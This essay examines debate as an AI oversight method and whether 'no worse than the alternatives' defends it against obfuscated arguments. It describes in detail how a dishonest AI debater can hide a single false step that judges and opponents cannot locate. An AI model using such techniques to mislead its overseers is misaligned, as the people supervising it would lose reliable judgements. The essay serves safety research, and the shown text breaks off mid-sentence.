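# Whether "No Worse than the Alternatives" Is an Adequate Defence of an Oversight Method

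## Debate as an oversight method and the flaws nobody can locate

Scalable oversight is AI safety research on how a weaker overseer can supervise a system whose work the overseer cannot check directly. In debate, one of its main methods, two AI systems argue for and against an answer, and a judge (a human, or a model weaker than the debaters) decides between them. The verdict is the training signal. Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed the method at OpenAI in *AI safety via debate* (2018).

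A known weakness of debate is that a debater can sometimes build a long argument for a false conclusion, with a few wrong steps that neither debater can identify. Researchers call this an obfuscated argument. Li, Xun and colleagues (2026), in *How to Have a Sensitive Debate*, describe it as a "major obstacle" for earlier theoretical work, and newer protocols, including their own, avoid it only for a restricted class of problems. One defence of debate is that other oversight methods fail on the same cases, or that debate does no worse on them than a simpler method would have done. Whether this defence is adequate depends heavily on what goes wrong in the debate.

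### What the judge cannot check

People can supervise some tasks by demonstrating what the machine should do. Other tasks they can't perform themselves, but they can recognise success when they see it, as in Irving and colleagues' example of a robot doing a backflip. Human judgement is not enough when an answer's flaws are too subtle for a person to spot, even in the finished answer.

Li and colleagues give a current example in which an AI agent carries out a research project in quantitative social science and submits a paper with its code. The agent has made many choices that the instructions didn't cover, and one of them may have been to compute statistics for hundreds of subpopulations and write up the most surprising one. Even an expert would find the finished work very hard to judge, and the reward can only depend on what the expert notices. Barnes, Christiano and colleagues (2020),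 in *Writeup*, describe the same problem with a human worker. If you hire a physicist and pay by how good the answers look to a layperson, you will get lazy and incorrect answers.

Debate is a zero-sum game in which a second AI is rewarded for exposing the first one's errors. In the basic version, both debaters see a question and state an answer, then take turns making short statements up to a limit, and a judge picks the winner. Developers would train the debaters on many such games, typically with two copies of one model, and could then use the trained model's answers without running a debate each time. The method depends on Irving and colleagues' claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie", which they treat as an empirical matter.

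*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from software. One model, the author, writes a large change to a codebase, and a second model, the reviewer, checks it. The reviewer says that one function returns the wrong value on a particular input. The author traces the function on that input and defends the value. The reviewer disputes one step of the trace, saying that a library call behaves differently. The author cites the library's documentation, and the reviewer answers that the production environment runs another version. The judge now only has to look up a version number and never has to understand the rest of the change.

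The full case for an answer is a tree, with the answer at the top, the claims that support it one level down, the claims that support those below them, and so on. A debate follows one path from the top to a single leaf, which is how a dispute about thousands of lines of code can be settled by a version number. The judge can learn something about the whole tree from that path only if the critic chose it well. Beth Barnes, one of the researchers who ran OpenAI's experiments with human debaters, told Daniel Filan on his podcast AXRP in April 2021 that a transcript is convincing only to someone who assumes that the unchallenged claims were correct. The reason to assume this is that an able opponent would have challenged a false claim.

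Irving and colleagues show exactly how the mechanism works with a counting example. Alice states how many primes there are up to some huge number *x*, and how many up to *x*/2. If her total is wrong, her count for at least one half of the range is wrong, and Bob says which. Alice splits that half again and Bob points again, until they disagree about a single number. The judge does some addition and subtraction along the way and tests that one number for primality. For numbers up to 2^*n*, this takes about *n* halvings, while checking every number would take 2^*n* tests. Bob only has to know which half is wrong at every split. In the theorem behind the proposal, he always knows this because both debaters have unlimited computing power.

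Amplification, also called IDA (for iterated distillation and amplification), works on the same kind of tree. A person splits a question too hard to answer directly into subquestions, has a model answer those, and combines the answers. For example, "Where should I go on holiday?" becomes questions about climate, flight prices and whether a passport will arrive in time. Developers then train the model on the combined answers so it can handle harder subquestions in the next round. Amplification builds its answer from all the branches, while in debate two adversaries follow only one. Irving and colleagues came up with debate while trying to understand amplification better, and they consider the two roughly equivalent. They think debate has the advantage that it can still work where a human would struggle to think of the right subquestions, because a trained opponent supplies them.

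### The physics debates

In the second half of 2019, Barnes and colleagues at OpenAI first tested the idea on people. Debaters who understood physics argued about puzzles from the book *Thinking Physics* before judges who found the puzzles confusing. In one puzzle, an ice cube containing a large air bubble floats in water, and the judges had to decide whether the water level falls, stays the same or rises when the ice melts. One debater honestly defended the right answer, while the other used whatever means worked to defend a wrong one. The researchers wanted judges to pick the right answer more than 90% of the time, with at most ten minutes to read and decide.

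Free-form argument did not get them there. Dishonest debaters dodged questions, pretended not to understand them and steered the exchange away from their weak spots. Even smart, motivated judges who spent about an hour on a debate did not make it reliable. So the team wrote rules. Each debater makes two to four short claims and objects to the other's claims, the next round takes up a single contested objection, and the judge's view of the last round decides the whole debate. Ambiguity needed a rule of its own, because in the iceberg debates "the iceberg" sometimes included the air bubble and sometimes didn't, depending on which was more convenient. The remedy was cross-examination: a debater may question a copy of the opponent as the opponent was at the moment of the original statement. (With human debaters, a teammate who hasn't seen the later rounds can stand in for the copy.)

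The follow-up project, which Barnes and Christiano reported in *Debate update* (2020), added a small score penalty for choosing which part of an argument to examine. A debater who knows of a real flaw can expect to earn those points back. The team also screened its judges, accepting people who got five out of five critical-reasoning questions right and at least one easy physics question wrong.

These rules dealt with evasion and ambiguity, but not with a failure that had already turned up in 2019, when Barnes was playing both sides of a debate about two pipes that squirt water. She believed that, friction aside, both pipes had to squirt equally far, since otherwise one could build a perpetual motion machine. As the dishonest debater, she could argue from Bernoulli's principle that fluid has lower pressure where it flows faster, so the pressure differs between the pipes and the water from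 one of them squirts further. As the honest debater, she was pretty sure that this was wrong but could not point to the mistake, even though she knew everything the dishonest debater knew.

By December 2020, Barnes and Christiano wrote that the project's main finding was that a dishonest debater can often create an argument with a fatal error that is very hard to locate, and that they had no fix. As far as they could tell, they could construct such an argument for every physics question they had been studying. Roughly, the debater starts with the answer they have to defend and finds a related claim that is probably true if the answer is right, about 50% likely to be true if it is wrong, and really helpful to their case if granted. They argue that the claim is true and that it implies the answer, then defend each of those two statements in the same way. After many rounds, the debater is either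 defending something true or has a stock of false but respectable-sounding claims they may assume, from which a false answer follows easily.

The experimental evidence for this is limited. Barnes told Filan, "We haven't robustly experimentally shown that you can in fact do this"; the team had come up with a number of these arguments, looked them over, and judged that someone who practised could get good at making them. When a reader of the 2020 post asked whether the team had shown the transcripts to other experts to see if they could find the flaws, the reply was "Not systematically". So there is no success rate, and no controlled test of how hard the flaws are to find. Brown-Cohen and colleagues make the stronger claim that obfuscation "emerged naturally" in the 2020 work and is therefore a likely outcome of training in some settings. The pipe debate fits that description, but the later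 physics examples look more like deliberate constructions by people hunting for weaknesses, and they tell us little about what training would produce. Rohin Shah, a DeepMind researcher who summarised the post in *Complex and subtly incorrect arguments as an obstacle to debate* (2021), wasn't sure whether to expect a problem in practice, though he thought it could be one.

### One false leaf among a thousand

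Barnes and Christiano also give the construction in pure logic, where nothing depends on anyone's skill at physics. A debater has to defend a statement F, which is false. She picks a statement A that is true with probability 50% as far as either debater can tell, and makes two claims:

- (1) A
- (2) A ⇒ F, that is, if A is true then F is true

Together these claims imply F. Since F is false, exactly one of them is false. If A is false, claim (1) is false, and claim (2) is true by the convention in logic that an "if" statement with a false condition counts as true. If A is true, claim (1) is true and claim (2) is false, because its condition is true but its conclusion, F, is false. Her opponent can work all of this out but still can't say which claim to attack, because he doesn't know whether A is true.

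She defends claim (1) with a fresh fifty-fifty statement B, and claim (2) with another one, C:

- (1.1) B ⇒ A
- (1.2) (B ⇒ A) ⇒ A
- (2.1) C ⇒ (A ⇒ F)
- (2.2) (C ⇒ (A ⇒ F)) ⇒ (A ⇒ F)

The second line of each pair looks needlessly roundabout. Why not defend A by claiming B and B ⇒ A? The trouble is that A might be true and B false, and then she would have planted a new error underneath a claim that was perfectly sound. The roundabout form avoids this. A true claim always splits into two true claims, and a false claim always splits into one true and one false. So the number of false claims at the bottom stays at one, and where it sits depends on facts that neither debater has:

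| A | B or C | The one false claim |
|---|---|---|
| false | B true | (1.1) |
| false | B false | (1.2) |
| true | C true | (2.1) |
| true | C false | (2.2) |

Each row has probability one quarter. The dishonest debater can split all four claims again in the same way, and then the eight that result. After *d* splits there are 2^*d* leaves, exactly one of which is false, so ten splits give 1,024 leaves. If the judge can check any single leaf with perfect accuracy but has time for only 20, chosen at random, she finds the false one with probability 20/1,024, about 2%. For an even chance she would have to check 512. An opponent who follows a single path down the tree has to guess right ten times in a row, which happens about 0.1% of the time. The argument takes the dishonest debater little work, because she never has to write out the tree. She needs only one new split per round, on whichever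 branch her opponent picked.

The prime-counting debate can break down in much the same way when the debaters have limited computing power. Barnes and colleagues consider debaters who can count exactly over short intervals and only estimate over long ones, but who know the true total for one long interval. Alice slightly overstates that total and divides the excess evenly between the two halves. Bob's estimates are too rough to show which half is wrong, so he guesses, and the excess on the branch he follows shrinks with every split. If Alice overstates the total by 8 and the interval contains 1,024 short blocks, only about 8 blocks have a wrong count, and Bob's guesses lead him to one of them less than 1% of the time.

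In all these cases both debaters may know by other means that the conclusion is false, as Barnes did from the perpetual motion argument. Barnes and Christiano give a cryptographic example using RSA-2048, a very large number that is the product of two primes. A quick test shows that the number is composite without revealing its factors. A dishonest debater claims that it has no prime factors because there are none below some number X and none above X. Both debaters know that at least one of these claims is false, but reliably saying which one would require the ability to factor RSA-2048, which neither debater has.

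An obfuscated argument is quite different from an ordinary lie, where the liar knows what she is covering up. Irving and colleagues suggested giving each debater access to the other's internal activations, which would make intentional lies "trivial to discover if not to refute". That is a sensible measure against a debater who knows where her argument is weak, but it achieves very little against an obfuscated argument, because neither debater knows where the flaw is. The flaw exists, but no participant can find it with the computation available.

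### What an honest argument looks like from the judge's seat

Now suppose the conclusion is true and the honest debater has given a long argument for it in which every step is correct. The dishonest debater replies that there is a mistake somewhere, though he can't say where. This is exactly what the honest debater had to say about the argument for F. If the judge checks 20 steps of the honest argument, she will find no mistake, but she will also find none about 98% of the time if she checks 20 of the 1,024 leaves under F.

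The judge could look for other signs of obfuscation, such as an argument that doesn't reflect how anybody came to believe the conclusion, or one with many steps that all have to be right. But honest arguments often have these features too. An honest expert often reaches an answer by intuitions and shortcuts, and has to replace these with a long explicit argument before a layperson can follow. When Barnes and Christiano drew up honest argument trees for two of the physics problems, each had around 30 nodes with less than half of the tree filled in. To side with the honest debater at the leaves, the judge often needed to be at least 99% confident, which Barnes and Christiano thought was probably unreasonable to ask.

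The resemblance breaks down if the honest debater can convince the judge that a flaw in the honest argument would have been easy to find. This should work in the RSA-2048 case, because the honest side relies on a proof that the primality test is correct. Finding a mistake in that proof is far easier than factoring the number, so the opponent's failure to find one is some evidence that the proof is sound. For this reason, Barnes and Christiano didn't expect this example to defeat debate. The honest debater has a harder task in the physics examples, because an expert's suspicion there tends to come from experience. Barnes told Filan that she might find an obfuscated argument about mechanics fishy, since energy arguments are usually simpler, but that in quantum physics she would have no idea what a reasonable argument looks like. The judge in a debate is in that second position by design. If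 she accepts every argument until someone exhibits a flaw, she will accept F, and if she rejects every long argument that someone claims is flawed, she will reject the honest ones too.

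## The comparative defence, premise by premise

A defender of debate can grant all of this and reply that debate is still no worse than the alternatives. That reply can mean at least four things:

- Other oversight methods have the same weakness.
- When debate meets an obfuscated argument, the judge does no worse than she would have done with a simpler method. This is the fallback claim.
- Debate is about as good as oversight is going to get.
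- Debate will fail at some point, but only after it has done enough useful work.

These claims need different evidence, and a person can hold any one of them without the others.

### Who has claimed what

The claim that other methods share the weakness comes from Barnes and Christiano, who wrote that obfuscation "might be an important quantitative limitation for both IDA and Debate". When a reader asked how it would affect amplification, a commenter replied that the equivalent of an obfuscated argument is a way of splitting up the question that includes subquestions the model can't answer. The combined answer is then wrong, and nobody can always tell such a breakdown from a sound one without unpacking all of it. The commenter promised a full post on this, but a later reader couldn't find it. Rohin Shah accepted the claim for much the same reason. The argument is plausible, but it is a few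 sentences long, and neither discussion reports a test on an actual amplification system.

The fallback claim is a reconstruction, because none of the papers discussed here states it outright. The claim is that, on questions where a debate becomes obfuscated, the judge is right at least as often after hearing the debate as she would have been using a simpler method, such as answering alone.

Barnes and Christiano originally hoped that debate could handle any problem in PSPACE, roughly the problems a computer can solve with a modest amount of memory, however long it takes. They now think that when debaters have limited computing power, one can only trust conclusions in a class called MA, where a reasonably short proof can be written out and checked quickly. This describes how much the set of trustworthy conclusions shrinks, but leaves open what happens to a judge who hears an obfuscated argument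 anyway and might be talked out of an answer she would have got right alone.

Filan asked Barnes how anyone could know that a protocol that works with human debaters is good enough for training powerful AI systems, and her answer came close to the claim that debate is the best method available. She hoped for something a bit better than "humans tried to break it and they couldn't", such as principled arguments that the rules exclude whole classes of dishonest strategy, but she thought the assurances would mostly look more like "well we can't do any better" than "actually yes, we should trust this". Debate first interested her because it seemed a reasonable version of the best one can expect. She said that if two equally matched agents argue and people don't even slightly favour the truth, "it seems like we're kind of screwed overall".

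This was a forecast about what kind of assurance researchers will have, and Barnes did not use it to excuse obfuscated arguments. Later in the same interview she said they make debate "significantly less powerful than we were hoping" and that debate would need another piece. The appeal to equally matched agents is also weakest against obfuscated arguments. In her debate about the two pipes, the sides were perfectly matched because she played both, and the honest side still had nothing to show the judge.

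In *Why I'm excited about Debate* (2021), the AI safety researcher Richard Ngo calls debate probably the most exciting existing direction in safety research. In the comments he agrees that it "eventually fails at some point", but hopes that people will first have used it "to solve alignment in a more scalable way". He adds that he has no particularly strong intuitions about whether this hope is justified. In the post itself, Ngo also applies the shared-weakness defence to a different problem. He isn't convinced that debate would remove unsafe traits that a model picked up in earlier training, but adds, "I don't think any other safety technique does so either".

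### Comparing real methods with real methods

Economists know a good general case for arguing this way. In *Information and Efficiency* (1969), Harold Demsetz objected to what he called the nirvana approach, in which a writer compares an existing, imperfect institution with an ideal one and counts every difference against the institution. (His target, according to Econlib's *Harold Demsetz*, was the economist Kenneth Arrow.) Demsetz wanted people to compare real arrangements with each other. He thought the nirvana approach was especially prone to three mistakes: assuming that the grass is greener elsewhere, believing in a free lunch, and supposing that people could be different from how they are. The Fraser Institute's *The Nirvana Approach* (2023) opens with the passage in which he named them.

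All three have counterparts in arguments about oversight. Methods that have been tested less tend to look better, and debate has been tested heavily. Barnes and her colleagues found obfuscated arguments because they spent many months trying to beat their own debate rules. Doing the same for amplification is much harder. As Barnes told Filan, a tree with 30 nodes needs 30 different people, so that nobody sees the whole context, while a debate over the same tree needs two debaters and a judge. Debate's flaw is well documented and amplification's is conjectured partly because debate is easier to test. Someone who moved from debate to amplification because of the 2020 result would be favouring amplification for being hard to test.

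Demanding that oversight extract everything a model knows is asking for a free lunch. Ngo thinks the OpenAI team asked for too much here. Much human knowledge rests on trained intuition, which is very hard to get at even when the person is trying to help. He would be pleased with a method that reliably reached part of what the debaters know. Dismissing a method because judges get tired or miss things is wishing for different people, since every method that relies on human judgement has to use the same humans.

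The strongest version of the comparative defence is that developers will supervise their systems somehow, that a flaw affecting every method they could use gives them no reason to change methods, and that criticism of a method is useful only if it names a better one.

### The argument set out

Written out in full, the defence has six premises:

1. Debate can go wrong when an argument contains a flaw that neither debater can locate.
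2. The other oversight methods go wrong on the same questions.
3. On those questions, the judge does no worse after a debate than she would have done with a simpler method.
4. On other questions, she does better after a debate.
5. Nobody is likely to find a method that does much better than debate.
6. Debate keeps working long enough to help researchers build something better.

People might conclude from some or all of these premises that debate is worth researching, that developers should prefer it to its rivals, or that developers may rely on it.

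The conclusion that debate is worth researching requires only a fair chance that debate helps on ordinary questions (premise 4), provided that the research does more good than harm. It would hold even if amplification had no trouble with obfuscation at all, because debate might still take fewer resources or be useful as a component of something else. Much of Ngo's case is for this conclusion. He argues that debate is specific enough for many people to run experiments on it, and that its adversarial form makes problems easier to spot. He also gives reasons not to be too discouraged by the 2020 result. The physics puzzles are counterintuitive enough to confuse people with PhDs in the subject, so they are weak evidence about fields that both debaters know thoroughly, and specialists might learn to refute the misleading arguments after a few weeks of practice. The debaters also couldn't make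 empirical predictions and test them, which is how people have often settled disputes that argument alone couldn't.

The proviso about harm matters because methods that get powerful behaviour out of a weak human signal also make AI systems more capable. Geoffrey Irving, the lead author of the original proposal, discussed this with Filan in the July 2022 podcast episode *Preparing for Debate AI with Geoffrey Irving*. He accepted that his work risks speeding up the arrival of very powerful AI, and said that any argument for it has to be that it advances safety more than capabilities.

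### When developers should prefer debate

To choose debate over a rival method, developers need to know how the two compare across all the questions they will face. The fallback claim (premise 3) makes this comparison easy. Suppose a judge working alone gets 70% of questions right, whatever their kind, and debate raises this to 90% when the debaters can find the flaws in each other's arguments. Suppose too that obfuscated arguments mislead her, and she gets only 20% of those debates right.

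| Debates with an obfuscated argument | Right, if obfuscation misleads her | Right, if the fallback claim holds |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 83% | 88% |
| 50% | 55% | 80% |

If the fallback claim holds, the judge gets at least 70% right even in the obfuscated debates, so debate beats direct judgement as long as some debates are free of obfuscation. If it doesn't hold, then with these numbers she would do better alone once more than about 29% of debates contained an obfuscated argument. Training rewards a dishonest debater for winning, so if obfuscated arguments win, they should become more common as training goes on. A low share measured early would therefore be poor evidence about a fully trained system.

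The premise that other methods go wrong on the same questions (premise 2) supports the defence less than it seems to. If two methods fail equally often on the same questions, those questions don't affect the ranking, which depends on the rest. But two methods can share a weakness without being equally affected by it. Barnes made this point about a related problem when Filan asked whether systems trained to convince people would come up with arguments that people wrongly find convincing. She thought that this applied somewhat to amplification (IDA) too, but that amplification was more likely to avoid it by luck: "if this problem exists debate will have it and IDA might have it".

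She was talking about optimised persuasion and didn't say whether obfuscation follows the same pattern, but there is some reason to think it does. Amplification, as Barnes described it, trains a model by imitation, and nothing in that training rewards it for producing a tree with a hidden error. Shah's explanation of how amplification fails also makes the obfuscation sound accidental, since the chosen way of splitting the question "happens to be one that ends up being obfuscated". In a debate, one side is rewarded for causing the obfuscation. Two methods could therefore be equally unable to deal with an obfuscated tree while one of them encountered such trees far more often.

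Debate, however, includes an honest debater who can object that the conclusion is false, whereas nobody in a basic amplification tree has that job. But the judge learns little from the objection if a dishonest debater raises the same one against every long honest argument.

The size of the tree also matters. Ngo compares debate with recursive reward modelling, a relative of amplification in which AI assistants help a person evaluate the next AI system. He thinks debate compares well because recursive reward modelling has to run the whole tree of assistants, but he notes that its trees may be much shallower. In the logical construction with one false leaf, a tree with five splits has 32 leaves, compared with 1,024 for a tree with ten. A judge with time to check 20 leaves therefore finds the false one 62.5% of the time instead of 2%. This assumes she can check the leaves, and each leaf in a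 shallow tree is a bigger question. Two methods can therefore both have the problem but fail at very different rates, though this doesn't show that recursive reward modelling handles obfuscation better.

Premise 2 also needs keeping up to date. In 2020 the alternatives to OpenAI's debate protocol were mostly other kinds of oversight method. They now include newer versions of debate, such as the one Brown-Cohen and colleagues designed in 2025 to avoid obfuscation. A defender of the older protocol has to compare it with those too.

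### Whether debate fails late enough

Ngo hopes that AI systems will become useful enough to help solve alignment before they reach the level of capability at which debate stops working.

He was replying to Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the earliest writers on AI alignment, who had argued in a comment on Ngo's post that a strong enough search will cause any human judge to fail. In Yudkowsky's example, a single AI outputs sentences and a person rates each one from 1 to 100. He sets aside obvious dangers, such as the AI seizing control of the rating button, and supposes that it only tries to get the highest rating for its next sentence. The rating is then the sentence's real value plus the rater's error, so an AI that searches for high ratings is searching for both.

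Suppose the value and error in a sentence's rating are independent and normally distributed around zero. If both have a variance of 1, a sentence rated 3 points above average has, on average, 1.5 points of real value and 1.5 of error. If the error has a variance of 10, a sentence rated 11 points above average has about 1 point of value and 10 of error. It is still better than a typical sentence, but by much less than its rating. Yudkowsky thinks the real situation is worse, because errors will be much larger for some sentences than for others, and a wider search is more likely to find the sentences with large errors. Early search engines ranked pages about omelets by how often they contained the word "omelet". This worked until spammers began to write pages that repeated the word endlessly, which hardly anyone had done before it was profitable. He argues that human judgement is roughly strong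 enough to handle the arguments other humans produce, so we should expect a system that searches much harder to make it fail in ways nobody can predict.

Ngo agreed with the argument and saw it as a reason to work on debate, which he hopes will let people reliably evaluate more complex arguments. A commenter called William_S replied with the example of an AI that could only output single steps of a mathematical proof, with a human rater judging each step without seeing the others. He wouldn't expect the rater's judgment to fail, because hard proofs don't need harder steps. Debate might work on other questions if arguments could be divided in the same way.

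This is a decent reply to Yudkowsky, whose example has no opponent and no division into steps. But it doesn't address obfuscated arguments, which already consist of small steps. A judge who hasn't been manipulated and who evaluates every step she sees correctly will usually still miss the false leaf. So debate can fail in two separate ways before it becomes useful enough, and fixing one may not fix the other.

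Developers could also try to keep systems below the capability level at which judges break. Another commenter, Ofer, raised the possibility of training systems only to roughly human level and running many copies. But Ofer added that getting a network to perform at human level in an aligned way could be harder than getting one to maximise its rating by breaking the rater.

Ngo would like debate to help evaluate candidate training processes and research paradigms for building safe AI. The case for a new training process is likely to be long and technical, and to depend on many steps being right. A flaw can go unnoticed in that sort of argument, so debate might do well on most scientific questions and still be weak on the ones his plan needs it to answer.

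### The premise that reliance needs

Suppose the comparative premises all hold: debate's rivals fail on the same questions, the fallback claim is true, debate does better elsewhere, and nobody will find anything much better. It still doesn't follow that developers may rely on debate. Imagine that human experts working alone catch 4% of the AI-written research papers with a serious hidden flaw, amplification catches 4%, debate catches 5%, and no possible method catches more than 6%. Debate would do better than either alternative but still miss 95% of the flawed papers.

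The conclusion that developers may rely on debate needs a seventh premise, that debate as it actually performs is good enough for the use they intend. The comparative premises can't establish this, because they only rank methods. Demsetz's argument can't either, because it helps someone who has to choose one of several real arrangements but doesn't show that she has to choose any of them. Requiring a minimum level of performance doesn't commit the nirvana fallacy, since the minimum can be well short of perfection and some real method may meet it.

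The hope that debate will last long enough comes closer to a defence of debate itself, because it concerns how much developers can accomplish with debate and would make sense even if there were no alternatives. But to rely on debate in the meantime, developers would have to know that it hadn't failed yet, which is difficult because an obfuscated argument looks much like a sound one to the judge.

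Elsewhere in his post, Ngo offers part of the missing premise. He argues that to prevent an existential catastrophe, reasoning only has to track the truth well enough to detect catastrophes, which should be much easier than finding the truth about every subtle question. He adds that harmful actions have consequences people can verify, so empirical evidence should help. He is right to set a standard for debate that doesn't depend on how other methods perform. But he doesn't estimate how often debate would meet it, and nobody can safely verify the most important consequences by letting them happen.

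Irving also seems to have had a standard of this kind in mind. When Filan suggested that it might be dangerous for debaters to learn a lot about the judge, Irving replied that he wouldn't feel "that safe" if his safety depended on a malicious debater understanding people badly. He wanted honest behaviour to be the best way to play the game. He wasn't fully confident that debate would achieve this ("It could still be that we are indeed not safe"), and he planned to try debate on early systems and reduce the uncertainty before anyone's safety depended on it.

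## What a judge can do when no flaw can be found

When an obfuscated debate ends, the judge can accept the argument, reject it, or set the debate aside and answer the question herself. Whether the fallback claim holds depends on which she does.

Theorists judge a debate protocol by its soundness and completeness. Li and colleagues call a protocol sound if an honest opponent almost certainly beats anyone defending a false claim, whatever the defender does. They call it complete if an honest defender of a true claim can always win, whatever the opponent does, provided a suitable argument exists. A judge can easily get soundness alone by rejecting everything, or completeness alone by accepting everything. The judge also gives up soundness by accepting every argument until someone exhibits a flaw, and completeness by rejecting every argument that someone says is flawed.

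### A thousand proposals

In an invented example, an AI system submits 1,000 proposals, of which 900 are good and 100 are bad. A judge working alone correctly assesses 70% of the good proposals and 70% of the bad ones. Debate correctly settles 450 of the good proposals and 20 of the bad ones. The debates on the other 450 good and 80 bad proposals end with an argument in which nobody can find a flaw.

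| What the judge does | Good proposals approved | Bad proposals approved |
|---|---|---|
| Judges all 1,000 directly, with no debate | 630 | 30 |
| Debates, then accepts the unsettled proposals | 900 | 80 |
| Debates, then rejects the unsettled proposals | 450 | 0 |
| Debates, then judges the unsettled ones directly, 70% right | 765 | 24 |
| The same, but the obfuscated arguments have lowered her to 50% | 675 | 40 |

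Only direct judgement with the judge's accuracy still at 70% beats having no debate in both columns. Accepting the unsettled proposals brings in 270 more good ones than having no debate, but also 50 more bad ones. Rejecting them keeps out all the bad proposals but loses 180 good ones. If the obfuscated arguments have confused the judge, she approves ten more bad proposals and 45 more good ones than she would have without debate. The debates are then still worth having if a bad approval does less than 4.5 times as much harm as a good approval does good.

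Overall accuracy doesn't show this. The confused judge is right about 735 proposals, compared with 700 when she works alone, so by that measure debate has helped. But somebody who approved all 1,000 without reading them would be right about 900. Anyone who claims that debate is "no worse" therefore has to specify which errors they are counting.

The example also assumes a fixed number of unsettled debates, but training would increase it. If the judge accepts unsettled arguments, all 100 bad proposals can eventually get through. If she rejects them, a dishonest critic can block a good proposal just by alleging a flaw, so approvals of good proposals can fall towards zero. Judging the unsettled proposals directly limits the damage. Even if every debate ended unsettled, a judge who was still right 70% of the time would approve 630 good proposals and 30 bad ones, the same as without debate. If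 her accuracy fell to 50%, she would approve 450 good proposals and 50 bad ones.

### What the fallback claim needs

The fallback claim holds only if the judge notices when a debate is unsettled. In the example she always does, although obfuscated arguments resemble sound ones. If she mistakes just nine of the 80 unsettled bad proposals for soundly defended ones and approves them, she will approve about 30.3 bad proposals in total on average, slightly more than with no debate.

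Her direct judgement also has to be as good as if she had never heard the debate. Developers can arrange this fairly easily by giving the unsettled questions to a second judge who hasn't seen the transcript, or by having the first judge write down her own answer before the debate. Without such a precaution, they need evidence to tell whether the debate has confused her. In the example, she has to judge at least 62.5% of the unsettled bad proposals correctly to keep bad approvals to 30 or fewer.

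Verdicts in settled debates must be at least as accurate as direct judgement would have been on the same questions. Otherwise the method can lose more accuracy on those questions than the fallback protects on the rest. The comparison must also account for training. If direct judgement decides the unsettled cases, training rewards proposals that fool the judge when she looks at them directly, so her accuracy may not stay at 70%.

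A debate can leave developers worse off in ways other than accuracy. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (2026) points out that honest debaters who keep to their task can still disclose information through the transcript that they shouldn't. A judge who answers alone avoids this risk because there is no debate transcript to read.

Even when all these conditions hold, the fallback claim may guarantee very little. On the hardest questions, the judge's direct judgement may be close to chance, so debate could match it and still be useless.

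### Debaters who can always find the flaw

The theorem behind the 2018 proposal avoids the judge's dilemma by assuming that the debaters have unlimited computing power. It concerns yes-or-no problems in PSPACE, those solvable with memory that grows at most polynomially with the length of the question. A typical one is whether the first player can force a win in a board game with a limited number of moves. She can if she has a move that leaves her a good next move whatever the reply, and so on until she wins. Likewise, the honest side in a debate can make a statement that leaves it a good answer to whatever the opponent says, and so on until the dispute comes down to something the judge can check in polynomial time.

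Barnes and Christiano used cross-examination to extend the result to NEXP, a class that includes problems whose proofs may be exponentially long. The hope was that debate could support any conclusion that has an argument whose individual steps a person can understand, even if the whole argument is too long for anyone to read.

The judge does very little of the work in this setting. *Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) counts how many bits of the debate and the question she has to inspect. Suppose Alice claims a result for a computation with 2^20 (about a million) elementary operations and writes down the outcome of each. Bob points to one he says is wrong. The judge then reads 23 bits, with 20 for the operation's location, one for the outcome Alice wrote down, and two for the operation's inputs. For any problem in PSPACE, the number of bits she has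 to inspect grows only with the logarithm of the question's length.

This judge should accept every argument until someone points out a flaw, because an honest Bob with unlimited computing power will find any flaw that exists.

### Debaters with limited computing power

Because real debaters have limits, Barnes and Christiano gave up the larger complexity classes in 2020 and settled for MA, which stands for Merlin and Arthur. Merlin, who may lie, writes a proof of polynomial length, and Arthur checks it in polynomial time using random numbers. An exponentially long argument doesn't qualify, however simple its steps.

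Barnes and Christiano thought a judge could still trust two sorts of argument. One is small enough that checking steps at random would turn up a single flaw, and the other is robust enough that it only goes wrong if many of its steps are wrong. If a quarter of an argument's 1,024 steps must be false before its conclusion fails, 20 random checks would expose a false conclusion 99.7% of the time, compared with 2% when a single false step is enough.

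They believed that many important decisions can't be justified by arguments that are small or robust enough, so a judge who trusts only such arguments has to ignore much of what experts know. If an argument is short enough to check in full, she hardly needs a clever debate, because both debaters can write out their complete proofs and a model trained to imitate human judgement can check them for mistakes.

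### Doubly-efficient debate

In 2023 Jonah Brown-Cohen, Geoffrey Irving and Georgios Piliouras turned the idea of writing everything down into a rigorous protocol. They called it doubly-efficient debate because it limits both the honest debater's work and the number of human judgements. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments*, a later post about the paper, illustrates the protocol with a researcher who wants to know whether caffeine helps college students learn. She plans to search the literature, drop studies with clear methodological flaws, keep randomised trials that measured final exams after at least six weeks, and analyse the results. Deciding whether a flaw is clear takes human judgement, so a thorough check of the analysis might require thousands of judgements.

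In the debate, Alice carries out the plan and writes down every step, including her prediction of what a human expert would say wherever the plan consults one. Bob points to a single step that he says is wrong. The judge looks at that step and makes at most one judgement. If the step is correct, Alice wins. Otherwise, Bob wins.

The theorem applies to any computation that people could verify one step at a time. The honest debater needs to do at most a logarithmic factor more work than the original computation, even against an opponent with far more computing power, and the number of human judgements stays constant however long the computation is. The judge can again accept an argument when nobody shows a flaw, this time because Bob can see every step and has enough computing power to check them all.

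The drawback is that Alice must write out every step. For a large change to a codebase, as Brown-Cohen and colleagues point out, she would have to document how and why every piece of the code works, in enough detail to answer any plausible criticism in advance. The opponent also adds less than one might expect. *Can AI Oversight Be Zero Knowledge?*, another 2026 paper, proves that any debate with an efficient honest opponent can be turned into a single prover's argument with the same guarantees. This fits the conclusion that limited debaters can support only what a written proof could.

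The post then describes an attempt to shorten the transcript. An AI system may solve a problem in far fewer steps than a person would need to follow the solution. Suppose it needs 1,000 steps, each of which expands into 1,000 that a person can judge. The full transcript then has a million steps. Alice could instead write down only her own 1,000 and let Bob choose one to expand, for a total of 2,000. But this makes obfuscation possible again. If one of Alice's 1,000 steps is false and neither debater knows which, Bob has to expand them all to be sure of finding it, which brings the total back to a million.

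One idea was to let Bob test whether Alice can answer the kind of questions she relies on. If she claims that a huge number has no prime factors in any of a series of intervals, Bob can multiply two primes he has chosen and ask a fresh copy of Alice where the factors of that number lie. He knows the answer, so he can catch her if she bluffs. This only works if Bob can make test questions that Alice can't tell from the real ones, and the post gives a counterexample from cryptography in which producing even one such question is too hard. A reader asked what would happen if Alice answered "I don't know". The reply was that this would only count against her if the test question was known to be about as hard as the real one, and that nobody had found a useful way to formalise this. The team was working on another protocol.

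### Prover-estimator debate

In the new protocol, which Brown-Cohen and colleagues published in 2025, Bob no longer has to say where the flaw is. He only has to say how likely each claim is to be true. Alice is the prover and Bob the estimator, and a debate goes as follows:

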